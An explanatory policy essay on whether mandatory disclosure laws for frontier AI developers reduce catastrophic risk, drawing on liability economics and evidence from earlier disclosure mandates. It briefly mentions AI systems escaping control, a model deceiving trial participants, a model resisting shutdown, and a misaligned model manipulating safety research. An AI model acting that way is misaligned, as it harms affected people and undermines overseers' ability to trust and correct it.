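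The bigger assumption is that developers know their own risk. A company's choice can reveal only what the company believes. If the careless developer in the first case believed it would cause $10 million of harm, it would choose liability and look like the careful one. That seems a real possibility for frontier AI, because developers discover some abilities only after training a model and, as Kokotajlo warned, competition can lead a company to overrate its own precautions. Such a menu should work better for hiring software, whose makers can count mistakes over thousands of decisions.

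A developer may also know its risk but not expect to pay for it. A company with $10 billion in assets might have a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 million. Like the careful developer, it would pick the liability track. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worst for the largest harms. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, accepts the case for holding AI companies liable but objects to technology libertarians who use it to argue against regulation. He argues that liability is pointless without suitable rules.

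Fryer's plan is only a partial argument against mandatory disclosure, because one of its two tracks is audited disclosure, which he evidently expects to produce more than forms. Someone persuaded by him might conclude that the weakness of SB 53 is its lack of an audit. The state could also keep a basic reporting duty on both tracks, which would give officials some information about companies that had misjudged themselves. Careful companies would then lose a little of the savings the menu was supposed to give them.

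### Fifty sets of rules

Many free-market analysts object less to disclosure itself than to individual states requiring it. By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 bills related to AI, according to FREOPP's *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State*. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, warns of 50 competing regimes whose compliance costs add up, and the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* calls this fragmentation "a tax on experimentation". In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares it to shipping on the medieval Rhine, where boats had to stop to pay toll after toll. Each toll might have been tolerable on its own, but the lord who set it had little reason to consider the others.

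Rinehart's figures suggest that if all 50 states passed laws like the 2025 RAISE Act, and each required separate work, a frontier developer would spend roughly 14,000 to 80,000 hours a year on compliance after the first year. At $150 to $250 an hour, that is $2.1 million to $20 million a year, or as much as 4 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold. The combined cost would be serious, even though the cost of any one law is not.

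So far the states have mostly copied each other. In late 2025 the Reason Foundation identified three different definitions of who was covered. California combined computing power with revenue, New York's original bill also counted training costs, and a Michigan bill used only spending. New York has since adopted the main California definitions. The remaining differences are smaller, such as New York's shorter deadline for incident reports, though *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the result as another unique state standard. A new office in New York's financial regulator can write further rules.

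These duties differ, but a developer can obey all of them. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines, even if it has to fill in two forms. The laws would conflict if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret, but no such case has come up among the three laws.

Kevin Frazier (2025), a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, described a more serious conflict to the House subcommittee that also heard Thierer. He argued that developers cannot afford 50 separate training runs, so one state's rule about training changes the model that everyone in the country receives. He contrasted this with a California pork law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2023, which in his view left out-of-state farmers free to raise pigs for other markets as they liked. With a California rule on training, people in Delaware would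 have to accept a model shaped by the laws of a state where they cannot vote.

Frazier's argument is strong against SB 1047, which would have required developers to take certain steps before they began training. It is much weaker against SB 53, because a company can write a second document about a model without training a second model. A disclosure law could still affect development indirectly, since a developer might change a model to avoid publishing something embarrassing about it. But Frazier would let states "specify disclosure obligations in particular contexts", while leaving the development of frontier models to Congress.

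The usual remedy for fragmentation is preemption. Rinehart has asked Congress for a narrow version, and Thierer wants Congress to displace state rules for frontier models entirely. Ball largely agrees with them. In 2024, months before he and Kokotajlo proposed their transparency measures, he and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein published an article calling on Congress to preempt state AI safety laws. A federal disclosure mandate that replaced the state ones would fully meet the objection to fragmentation. Preemption without a federal mandate would also end the fragmentation, but it would leave the public with only what companies chose to publish.

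## Whether catastrophic AI risk is an information problem or an externality

Weil considers the core problem an externality, not ignorance. If he is right, even a single federal disclosure mandate would be a poor remedy, because it would require a developer to report its risks but not to pay for them.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) calls this kind of error regulatory mismatch. For example, a government worried about pollution from data centres might tax heavy computing. But if it worried that too few companies could afford to build AI, it should subsidise computing, and the tax would make things worse. A legislature therefore needs to know what has gone wrong before it can tell whether disclosure will help.

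### Informed customers who still buy the risky model

Suppose a bank is choosing between two AI models that do its work equally well. One costs $10 million a year, and terrorists could use it to get help with a pathogen. The other costs $11 million because its developer spends more on preventing this. Both developers publish everything they know.

The bank can read every page and still sensibly buy the cheaper model, because its one contract will hardly change the chance of a pandemic. Its employees might die in that pandemic and might well prefer that every company bought the safer model, but no single customer can bring that about by paying the extra million. A used-car buyer who hears about a failing gearbox, by contrast, would have to pay for the repair himself.

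### A company cannot lose more than it owns

Liability would give the developer a reason to avoid harming strangers, but that reason is weaker when the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a company in that position takes too little care and may also take up activities too dangerous to be worthwhile.

Let *A* be a company's assets, *H* the harm it might cause, *x* its spending on precautions and *p(x)* the chance of a disaster at that level of spending. Society does best when *x* + *p(x)H* is as small as possible. If *A* is smaller than *H*, a company liable for any disaster will instead minimise roughly *x* + *p(x)A*, so it will spend less on precautions than is best for society.

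Ball accepts this argument. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* he calls catastrophic risks "massive negative externalities" and imagines that someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. He puts the company's value at $800 billion, so the most the company could lose is 16 percent of the damage.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of this attack by 0.1 percentage points. Society gains 0.001 × $5 trillion, or $5 billion, so the precaution is well worth its cost. The company gains only 0.001 × $800 billion, or $0.8 billion, so taking the precaution would leave it $1.2 billion worse off, whether or not it published these figures.

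The gap depends on the size of the disaster. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The table applies the same 0.1-point reduction in risk to disasters of those sizes.

| Disaster | Total harm | Share an $800 billion company could lose | Value of the precaution to society | Value to the company |
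|---|---|---|---|---|
| As costly as Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 100% | $125 million | $125 million |
| Ball's cyberattack | $5 trillion | 16% | $5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| As costly as the pandemic | $16 trillion | 5% | $16 billion | $0.8 billion |

State laws count $1 billion of damage from one incident as catastrophic, and a company worth $800 billion could pay that many times over. For disasters of that size, the company's incentives depend on whether it expects a court to make it pay. A start-up worth $2 billion would run out of assets much sooner.

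*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of liability for environmental damage have found strong signs of the judgment-proof problem. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses exceptions, in which a company with limited assets is too careful. This can happen because the company can no longer lose in a disaster the money it has already spent on safety. The effect is tiny in the example. If the chance of disaster were 0.2 percent, it would reduce the real cost of the $2 billion precaution by about $4 million.

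The liability rule matters more. Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, because a careful company then owes nothing. Suppose the $2 billion precaution lowers the yearly chance of the attack from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Without it, the company expects to lose $2.4 billion a year under either rule. Under strict liability, taking the precaution raises the company's expected cost to $3.6 billion, because it still expects to lose $1.6 billion from attacks, so it skips the precaution. Under negligence its only cost is the $2 billion, so it takes the precaution.

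Negligence therefore narrows the gap, but a court has to know which precautions were reasonable and whether the company took them. Disclosure could supply some of that knowledge. Most other remedies for the externality need information too. Shavell listed compulsory insurance, minimum assets, liability for related parties, safety regulation and criminal penalties, but not disclosure. He did note that regulation is only as good as the regulator's ability to design it, and that compulsory insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer cannot observe its precautions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats unpriced risk as the fundamental market failure in an economy of AI agents and proposes requiring companies to post financial guarantees, but warns that underwriters cannot price the largest risks without reliable data.

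Weil's plan for harms too large for a company to pay for has the same need. Courts would award punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that a much larger one had been possible. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it adds $2 billion in punitive damages, the expected cost of that risk, and the company pays while it still can. Someone has to estimate the 0.2 percent, and the developer's own test results would be an obvious place to start. Weil concedes that the plan works badly if no smaller accident is likely to come first.

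So the externality objection shows that disclosure is insufficient for the largest harms, which is a weaker claim than that it is useless.

### Other people who could act on a disclosure

In the cyberattack example, the company will take the precaution only if doing so becomes worth another $1.2 billion a year to it or becomes much cheaper. The fines under the state laws are too small to make up the difference. But disclosure also reaches people who are not customers, and some of them can affect whether the precaution is worthwhile for the company.

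**Voters and legislators.** The public includes the potential victims, who have reason to care about a harm that customers ignore. A company might respond before any law passes. If it thinks publishing weak safeguards creates a 10 percent chance of a law that would cost it $12 billion, avoiding that risk is worth $1.2 billion. This works only if people understand the disclosure before a disaster happens and the legislature is willing to impose something stricter than more disclosure. Voters can't respond to confidential reports that only officials see.

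Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* describes SB 53 as resting on the theory that published information will discipline companies through markets, stakeholders and reputation. It rejects that theory for frontier AI, partly because the law does not stop a developer from releasing a model that fails the developer's own tests. This is a fair criticism of the law as a safety rule. It also implies that disclosure will not worry a company very much unless legislators are ready to prohibit such releases.

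Many of a developer's employees already know about its risks, so publication mostly lets them compare the company's public claims with what they see at work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a provision in OpenAI's framework that lets employees request a summary of test results and of the internal safety group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who has read that summary can tell whether the public report is more optimistic. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that openness about models used inside the company can reassure board members and safety teams that management takes the danger seriously.

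Employees have influence only if the company finds them hard to replace and the law protects them when they speak up. They may also own shares, in which case a delayed release costs them money too.

**Insurers and investors.** Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that standardised disclosures would help insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors reward safer companies. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. In their formula, an investment is worth its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, and the expected return leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it. A perfectly informed investor in Ball's example would have a financial reason to worry about losing $800 billion, but not about the other $4.2 trillion. Similarly, a company has little reason to buy insurance for damage it could never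 be made to pay for, so *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that the law would have to require such insurance.

**Rival developers.** Suppose one developer has built the $2 billion safeguard and publishes enough detail for a rival to copy it for $500 million. If the rival is also worth $800 billion and poses a similar risk, the safeguard is worth $800 million to it, so it copies the safeguard and society gains $5 billion. The rival still ignores 84 percent of the harm, but disclosure has made the safeguard cheap enough to be worth copying. This is probably the most natural way for disclosure to reduce an externality without anyone threatening the company.

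But it requires technical detail that a general safety framework does not provide. It also does little to get the safeguard built. Friedman points out that companies have trouble profiting from safety tools because others can easily copy them, so the industry develops too few. Publication spreads existing tools but may weaken the incentive to invent new ones.

Disclosure can also make competing developers hurry. Weil gives a related example in which Meta releases a model openly, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI becomes less careful because its rivals are catching up. News that a competitor had reached a major capability might have the same effect. Friedman would counter this by making all frontier developers share any damage that one of them could not cover. They would then have a strong reason to read one another's safety reports. Five companies worth $800 billion each could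 together pay $4 trillion, or 80 percent of the damage in Ball's example.

**Defenders.** If a developer finds that a new model can break into widely used software, the software's makers can repair it before the model is released, which reduces the harm even if the developer's own precautions don't change. If repairs cut the possible damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $1 billion to society and $0.8 billion to the company. The externality almost disappears, and the $2 billion precaution is no longer worth its cost to either.

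Defenders need specific information early. A system card published on release day comes too late, and a public statement that a model is good at hacking does not identify which program to fix. A private warning to the software's makers would be more useful than either. Defence against a new pathogen is much slower because, even with an early warning, scientists must still develop a vaccine.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

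Ball uses "catastrophic risks" to mean damage from people who misuse AI, and he is sceptical that an AI system will want to kill or enslave anyone. The state laws also cover other dangers, including models that escape human control. The kind of danger affects who can usefully act on a disclosure.

Accidents come closest to an ordinary information problem. If an AI agent wipes a hospital's records, the hospital and its patients suffer first, so a hospital that knows an agent fails often has good reason to choose another. That reason weakens as more of the damage falls on people other than the customer, as when an agent that manages one power company's equipment causes a blackout in several states.

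Misuse fits the externality argument much better. The attacker chooses the victims, who may be on a different continent from the developer and its customers. Those who can repair the targets are best placed to use a disclosure, but publishing too much may also help the attacker.

Loss of control is less clear-cut, because the developer may be among the victims. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which all the competitors face the same danger, unlike an ordinary externality, which only outsiders bear. A developer who expected to die in the disaster would have a strong personal reason to avoid it, but that reason weakens if he thinks a rival will build the system anyway. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who held back on AI and humanoid robots until he decided that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

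A developer may also be wrong about the danger, in which case better information could change its behaviour directly. If it learned that its own system was likely to act against it, it would become more careful without a lawsuit or a new law. Employees, boards and outside scientists can help most, because the danger may arise while the company is using a model for its own research. At that stage customers would not yet have access to the model, and software makers would have no particular flaw to repair. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that a misaligned model used for research could manipulate the safety research itself.

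### Risks that developers do not know about

A disclosure law can reveal only what a company has found out, and it may discourage the company from finding out more. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies companies that must pay to learn how dangerous their products are.

Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and is equally likely to bring good or bad news. Publishing good news would raise the company's profits by $50 million, and publishing bad news would cut them by $40 million. If the company may keep bad news secret, the test is worth half of $50 million, or $25 million, so the company runs it. If it has to publish either result, the test is worth only $25 million minus $20 million, or $5 million, and the company skips it. The mandate has left everyone knowing less, including the company. (The full model also accounts for what buyers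 infer from silence, which this example ignores.)

Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society. Mandatory disclosure would be clearly better if the government could also perfectly control how much companies investigate their products' risks, but real testing rules have gaps. American bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. An AI law might likewise require developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, but miss a dangerous ability that nobody had thought of.

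Their model deals with products that hurt the people who buy them, so it does not fully apply to catastrophic AI risk. Customers who care little about harm to strangers will not punish a bad test result much, which makes testing safer for the company, but regulators and plaintiffs might punish it heavily. Developers also want to know what their models can do, which gives them a reason to test regardless of disclosure. The mandate could therefore discourage testing a lot or hardly at all, and the theory alone is not enough to determine which.

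SB 53 only partly solves the problem. As Stanford Law School notes, it prescribes no testing protocol and does not define an adequate risk assessment. Developers have to summarise their assessments, so an expert reader might notice a missing test, but a thin assessment can satisfy the law. A legislature could require particular tests. It could also adopt Ball and Ramakrishnan's milder suggestion and make developers disclose which tests they ran and whether they had stopped testing.

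For some risks, no adequate test exists. Weil argues that nobody knows how to make AI systems safe at arbitrarily high levels of capability, so neither a regulator nor a developer can write rules that would ensure it. Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably predict the effects of their systems, and they note that securities law protects companies whose forecasts turn out to be wrong. If a disclosure law demanded confident predictions, developers would probably present guesses as if they were certain. A statement such as "we do not know whether this model would resist being shut down" would be more valuable to legislators.

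### Evidence that publication changes precautions

Ignorance is a large part of the problem for legislators, defenders and customers exposed to accidents, and for developers who have misjudged their own models. Disclosure can reduce it if someone has done the testing. But for a disaster like Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack, the developer's incentive to prevent it is weak mainly because of an externality. A free-market analyst who accepts his figures therefore has reason to want more than disclosure. Ball wants private institutions to oversee developers, though partly for political reasons.

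It is still unclear how much publication changes what developers do. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 12 revisions of safety frameworks at seven companies. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so if every addition counts as a tightening, the changes in each direction were about equal.

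Zhu also compared eight of the revisions from before and after January 1, 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The share of changes that weakened a commitment was 78 percent before that date and 72 percent after it. Eight revisions, split into groups of three and five, are far too few to show that the law had any effect. Readers also can't tell from the documents how carefully a company works. A company might drop an outdated promise while improving its safeguards, or keep a promise in the document without following it.

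Researchers could get better evidence by measuring the precautions themselves, such as how long outside testers need to defeat a model's safeguards, how much computing power a company spends on safety tests, and how often it delays a release after a bad result. They could then compare companies that published little before SB 53, such as xAI, with those that already published most of what the law requires. If the law works through publication, precautions should improve more at the companies that had to publish more. There are only a handful of such companies, so detailed histories of particular decisions may be more convincing than statistics.

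The Meta case provides little evidence about externalities, because the leaked chatbot rules endangered Meta's own users, whose parents could complain or take them off the service. Stronger evidence would be a developer that published a weakness, was criticized for it, and then paid for an expensive safeguard that protected only people who don't use its products.

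## What earlier disclosure mandates achieved

Economists have studied the effects of older disclosure laws since the 1960s. The best studies compare companies or hospitals that had to disclose information with similar ones that did not. Some laws changed behaviour considerably, others had little effect, and at least one seems to have hurt the people it was meant to help.

### Company accounts

Since 1933 American companies have had to register most new share issues and publish details about them. Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, tested whether investors had done better as a result. According to ProMarket, he compared every new industrial stock issue worth more than $2.5 million from 1923 to 1928 with every one worth more than $5 million from 1949 to 1955. He followed their prices for five years relative to the market, so a stock that rose by half while the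 market rose by half counted as unchanged. If promoters in the 1920s had fooled their customers, the older issues should have done worse relative to the market than the later ones.

Stigler concluded that the Securities Act of 1933 had no important effect on the quality of new securities. He did find that results varied much less among securities issued after the law than among those issued before it, and he attributed this to the regulator keeping risky young companies off the market. But results could also have varied less because investors bought fewer frauds.

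Comparing two such different decades is a weak test. The five years after a 1928 issue included the crash and most of the slump that followed, and adjusting for the market average does not remove all their effects. According to a working paper from the FTC, the federal consumer protection and competition agency, both Stigler and his critics also ignored disclosure requirements that existed before 1933, so his earlier period was not free of mandates.

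In *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973), George Benston compared two groups of New York Stock Exchange companies over the same period, when the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 began to require regular financial reports. One group already published its sales figures and the other did not, so the law should have affected the second group more. Share prices in the two groups behaved much the same, and Benston found no measurable benefit to investors. However, the exchange already required its companies to publish accounts, so he was measuring the effect of a fairly small addition.

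The 1964 amendments to the securities laws extended the reporting rules to large companies whose shares traded over the counter, outside the exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) compared these companies with listed ones that had followed the rules for decades. Between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, shares in the most affected companies beat those of comparable listed companies by 11.5 to 22.1 percent. Shares in the most affected companies also rose by about 3.5 percent in the weeks around the announcement that a company had begun to comply.

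Greenstone and colleagues concluded that the gains to shareholders far exceeded the cost of compliance. They could not tell how much of the gain came from better management and how much from insiders taking less for themselves. Their design is still much better than Stigler's, because it compares two groups of companies over the same years.

It is less clear that a similar law would work for AI. Guha and colleagues point out that securities disclosure has unusual support: shareholders can bring large lawsuits over false statements, analysts interpret long filings and their views move the share price, and investors who dislike what they read can sell within minutes. People have no comparable way to shed their exposure to an AI-assisted pandemic. Guha and colleagues also cite research on international accounting standards, which found that the benefits were concentrated in places that strengthened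 enforcement at the same time.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had already been visiting restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the result.

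Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, collected every inspection from 1996 to 1998, revenue records for 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California. Before the introduction of hygiene grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5 percent more than one with a B. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent and, by Jin and Leslie's estimate, cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent.

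Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Until they did, restaurants there received a card but could choose whether to display it, and their hygiene improved almost as much as it did where display was mandatory. This fits the theory that good sellers will disclose voluntarily, and suggests that the standard grade mattered more than the duty to post it. Jin and Leslie warned, though, that these restaurants may have expected display to become mandatory soon.

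Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the 20 percent illness finding in 61 percent of the debates the researchers could identify. Ho and his co-authors had wanted to build on that result with a randomised trial in Seattle, but they ended up overturning the finding.

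They extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law. The longer records showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It struck the south of the state in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contamination at one large egg ranch, and was dying out when Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grades. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which had escaped the outbreak. Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades, but its salmonella rate fell by 41 percent in 1998, twice as much as in Los Angeles.

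Ho and colleagues then ran the original statistical model as if the other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the estimated effect was about as large as the one in Los Angeles. When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected a flaw in the model, the effect of the grades disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply published under the same title, stood by their conclusion. They confirmed that illness fell more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California, but not significantly more than in the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Such spillovers seem unlikely to explain much, because salmonella began to fall in those counties well before 1998, and Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of them.

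They did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. But losing the illness result also weakens the finding on scores, because Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital data to show that kitchens really were cleaner. Inspectors may instead have become more generous once a bad grade could drive customers away. Ho had already studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge*. According to the Transparency Policy Project, which tracks disclosure policies, he found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

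The evidence that customers respond is stronger. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second. The city already had the scores, so the gain came from showing them where people were choosing a restaurant.

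### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital in December 1990 and by surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania started in November 1992. Early studies were very favorable because deaths among New York's bypass patients fell sharply.

A surgeon can lower his death rate by operating better or by choosing healthier patients. A surgeon with 90 ordinary patients, each with a 2 percent risk of dying, and ten very sick ones, each with a 20 percent risk, can expect 3.8 deaths in 100 operations. If he turns the very sick patients away, his expected death rate falls to 2 percent without any improvement in his work. The states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see things about a patient that databases don't record.

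In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found a way to detect this by studying about 1.8 million elderly heart-attack patients nationwide from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can decline to operate, but almost everyone who survives the first minutes of a heart attack goes to hospital, so report cards could hardly change who was in the sample.

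Compared with other states, bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania shifted towards healthier patients, and hospital spending rose by about 4 percent. Among sicker patients, defined as those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. In one version of the analysis, the share who died within a year also rose, by about 0.8 percentage points, but the other version showed no significant difference.

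When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, they too found that the death rate had fallen, by about one percentage point. The published measure improved while outcomes for the sickest heart patients got worse. In a survey they cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons admitted accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

One benefit was that teaching hospitals took a larger share of the sickest patients, who probably had the most to gain from good care. Dranove and colleagues also warned that they had measured at most the first four years. Hospitals may have improved later, and weak surgeons may have left the field.

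Other mandates have backfired in different ways. Guha and colleagues cite experiments in which advisers who had to reveal a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and their clients felt awkward about rejecting it. They also cite a study which found that requiring petrol stations to publish their prices weakened competition by making it easier for the stations to coordinate.

### Pollution, drinking water and mines

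The closest precedents for disclosure about catastrophic AI risk are laws about harm to people who did not choose the product. In 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, Congress required American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they released every year. These reports make up the Toxics Release Inventory.

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in little more than a decade. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out, so investors had learned something from them. It is hard to tell how much disclosure contributed to the fall in releases, because the law covered factories throughout the country at once, which left no obvious comparison group, and other pollution rules became stricter in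 the same years. Some of the reported reductions may also not have been real. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton checked company reports against government air monitors in 2006 and found that large reported reductions did not always appear in the monitor readings.

From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to give their customers an annual report on contaminants and violations, but only the larger suppliers had to mail it to every household. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead followed 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003 and found that the mailing rule reduced violations by 30 to 44 percent, and serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

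A household cannot usually switch to another water company, so ordinary competition does not explain this. More likely, managers and local politicians did not want to send every local voter a list of violations. This is encouraging for AI disclosure, because the potential victims of a catastrophe cannot protect themselves by switching developers either.

A later paper by Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Olmstead, *Sampling Out* (2009), is less encouraging. It found that Massachusetts suppliers took extra water samples to avoid violating the rule on coliform bacteria. A system that took fewer than 40 samples in a month broke the rule if two were positive, but one that took 40 or more could have up to 5 percent positive. A manager with two bad samples out of 30 could therefore take ten more and, if they were clean, comply with exactly 5 percent, even though the water was no cleaner. This may explain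 some of the earlier drop in violations.

Perhaps the most useful result comes from mine safety. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies that file reports with the securities regulator to include their mines' safety records, even though anyone could already look these up on a government website. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Hans Christensen and colleagues compared those companies' mines with mines under other owners. At the reporting companies' mines, safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while output per worker fell by about 0.9 percent.

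The facts were already public, so the effect must have come from a change in who saw them, or from executives having to put them in a document that they sign. This improvement is harder to fake than a fall in self-reported pollution because federal inspectors issue the citations. Productivity fell, which suggests that the companies gave up some of it to achieve the improvement.

### Why two reviews of the evidence disagree

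Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" in a 2011 article and expanded the argument in their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They were mostly concerned with documents for ordinary people facing unfamiliar decisions, such as mortgage disclosures, privacy policies and surgical consent forms. They argued that people do not read these documents, do not understand them if they do, and often do not want to make the decision themselves. Each new form also leaves people with less attention for the others. Guha and colleagues note that Californians see cancer warnings on so many products that they often ignore them.

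Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that legislators keep passing disclosure laws because a duty to disclose attracts people who could not agree on anything stronger, and costs the government little. The alliance between Ball and Kokotajlo fits that description well. Their proposal may still be good, but political support for a disclosure law is poor evidence that the law will work.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They compared policies on subjects from company accounts to workplace chemicals, and concluded that disclosure works when it becomes part of the routines of both the people who use the information and the organisations that disclose it. People must use the information in decisions they already make, and the organisations must notice the response and change what they do. A hygiene grade on a restaurant door, for example, reaches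 diners while they are deciding where to eat.

The two reviews disagree partly because they cover different laws. Few of the failures that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe involve disclosures read by professionals, whereas thousands of professionals read company accounts. The reviews also define success differently. The water reports probably failed if a law must help ordinary readers choose, since few households can have studied the contaminant tables, but they did well if it is enough that suppliers broke the rules less often.

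Both sides also used the Los Angeles study. Fung, Graham and Weil based their model case of restaurant grading entirely on it, according to Ho and colleagues. Ben-Shahar and Schneider at first accepted it as an example of effective simplification, but by 2014 they doubted the "sensational" fall in illness. The reanalysis therefore weakens the optimists' case more. The mine and water studies still support their theory, but the optimists lose the example that seemed to show that a simple label had saved people from serious harm.

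Safety frameworks and system cards are long technical documents whose main audience is officials, researchers, journalists and large customers. Most people will never read them, so they would fail as consumer labels, but they should be judged by whether their main audience responds.

### How frontier AI compares

The older laws suggest four conditions for success. Frontier AI disclosures, as the state laws now define them, meet them only in part.

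| Condition | An earlier law that met it | Frontier AI disclosures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures that readers can compare | Company accounts: standard financial figures | Each developer chooses its own tests and danger thresholds | Poor |
| Identifiable users who can act | Water reports: local customers who also vote | Experts, large customers and legislators can act; most potential victims cannot | Fair |
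| Outcomes frequent enough to check | Mine records: regular inspections and injuries | No catastrophes to count, and few incidents that must be reported | Poor |
| Little room for gaming | Mine citations: federal inspectors issue them | The developer designs, runs and summarises its own tests | Poor |

An investor can compare the profits of two companies because both follow the same accounting rules. But if one AI developer reports that its model stayed below the company's "high" threshold for biological weapons, and another reports that its model reached "level 3", a reader cannot tell which model is more dangerous. The experience of Los Angeles restaurants suggests that a government could help by running or specifying a common test, even if developers could still choose whether to publish the results.

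What developers measure also matters. Guha and colleagues prefer disclosures about how a system performs to disclosures about how its developer built it. Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta trained on carefully selected scientific papers. It still produced false science much as other models did, so knowing its training data would not have told a user much. The risk assessments that SB 53 asks for at least address the right subject.

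A common measure can still mislead if its readers want different things. Leslie made this point about health insurers in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005). A single grade would not serve both a customer who wants the cheapest plan and one who wants the best care, and insurers might change their behaviour to raise the grade even if it measured the wrong things. A single safety score for AI models would have the same problem, because a hospital worried about false answers and an official worried about pathogens need different tests.

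Frontier AI disclosures are better used than critics of consumer disclosure might expect, because only a handful of companies file them and a small community of specialists reads them closely. The mine study suggests that the executives who must approve a disclosure are also an audience for it. But water suppliers answered to the people who drank their water, while an AI developer's customers may have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

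The hardest condition to meet is that outcomes be frequent enough to measure an effect. Ho and colleagues found that hospital admissions for food poisoning were so irregular that their planned trial in Seattle would probably have missed even a 20 percent reduction. Catastrophes are far rarer. If disclosure cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance of a decade without one would rise from about 90 to 95 percent. The decade would most likely pass without a catastrophe even if there were no disclosure law, so nobody could tell from the record whether the law had worked.

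Ho and colleagues solved a similar problem by counting milder cases. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year but 1,701 confirmed illnesses. An AI law could likewise require reports of near misses, such as a stolen model that the thieves never used or a safeguard that failed without hurting anyone. SB 53's incident reports mostly leave such cases out.

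A comparison group will also be hard to find. The mine study used similar mines under other owners for comparison, and the 1964 study used listed companies. New York's and Illinois's laws start a year after California's, but a developer publishes one framework for the whole country, so researchers can learn almost nothing from the delay. The only early figures on the effect of SB 53 come from Zhu's comparison of framework revisions, which covers too few documents to be conclusive.

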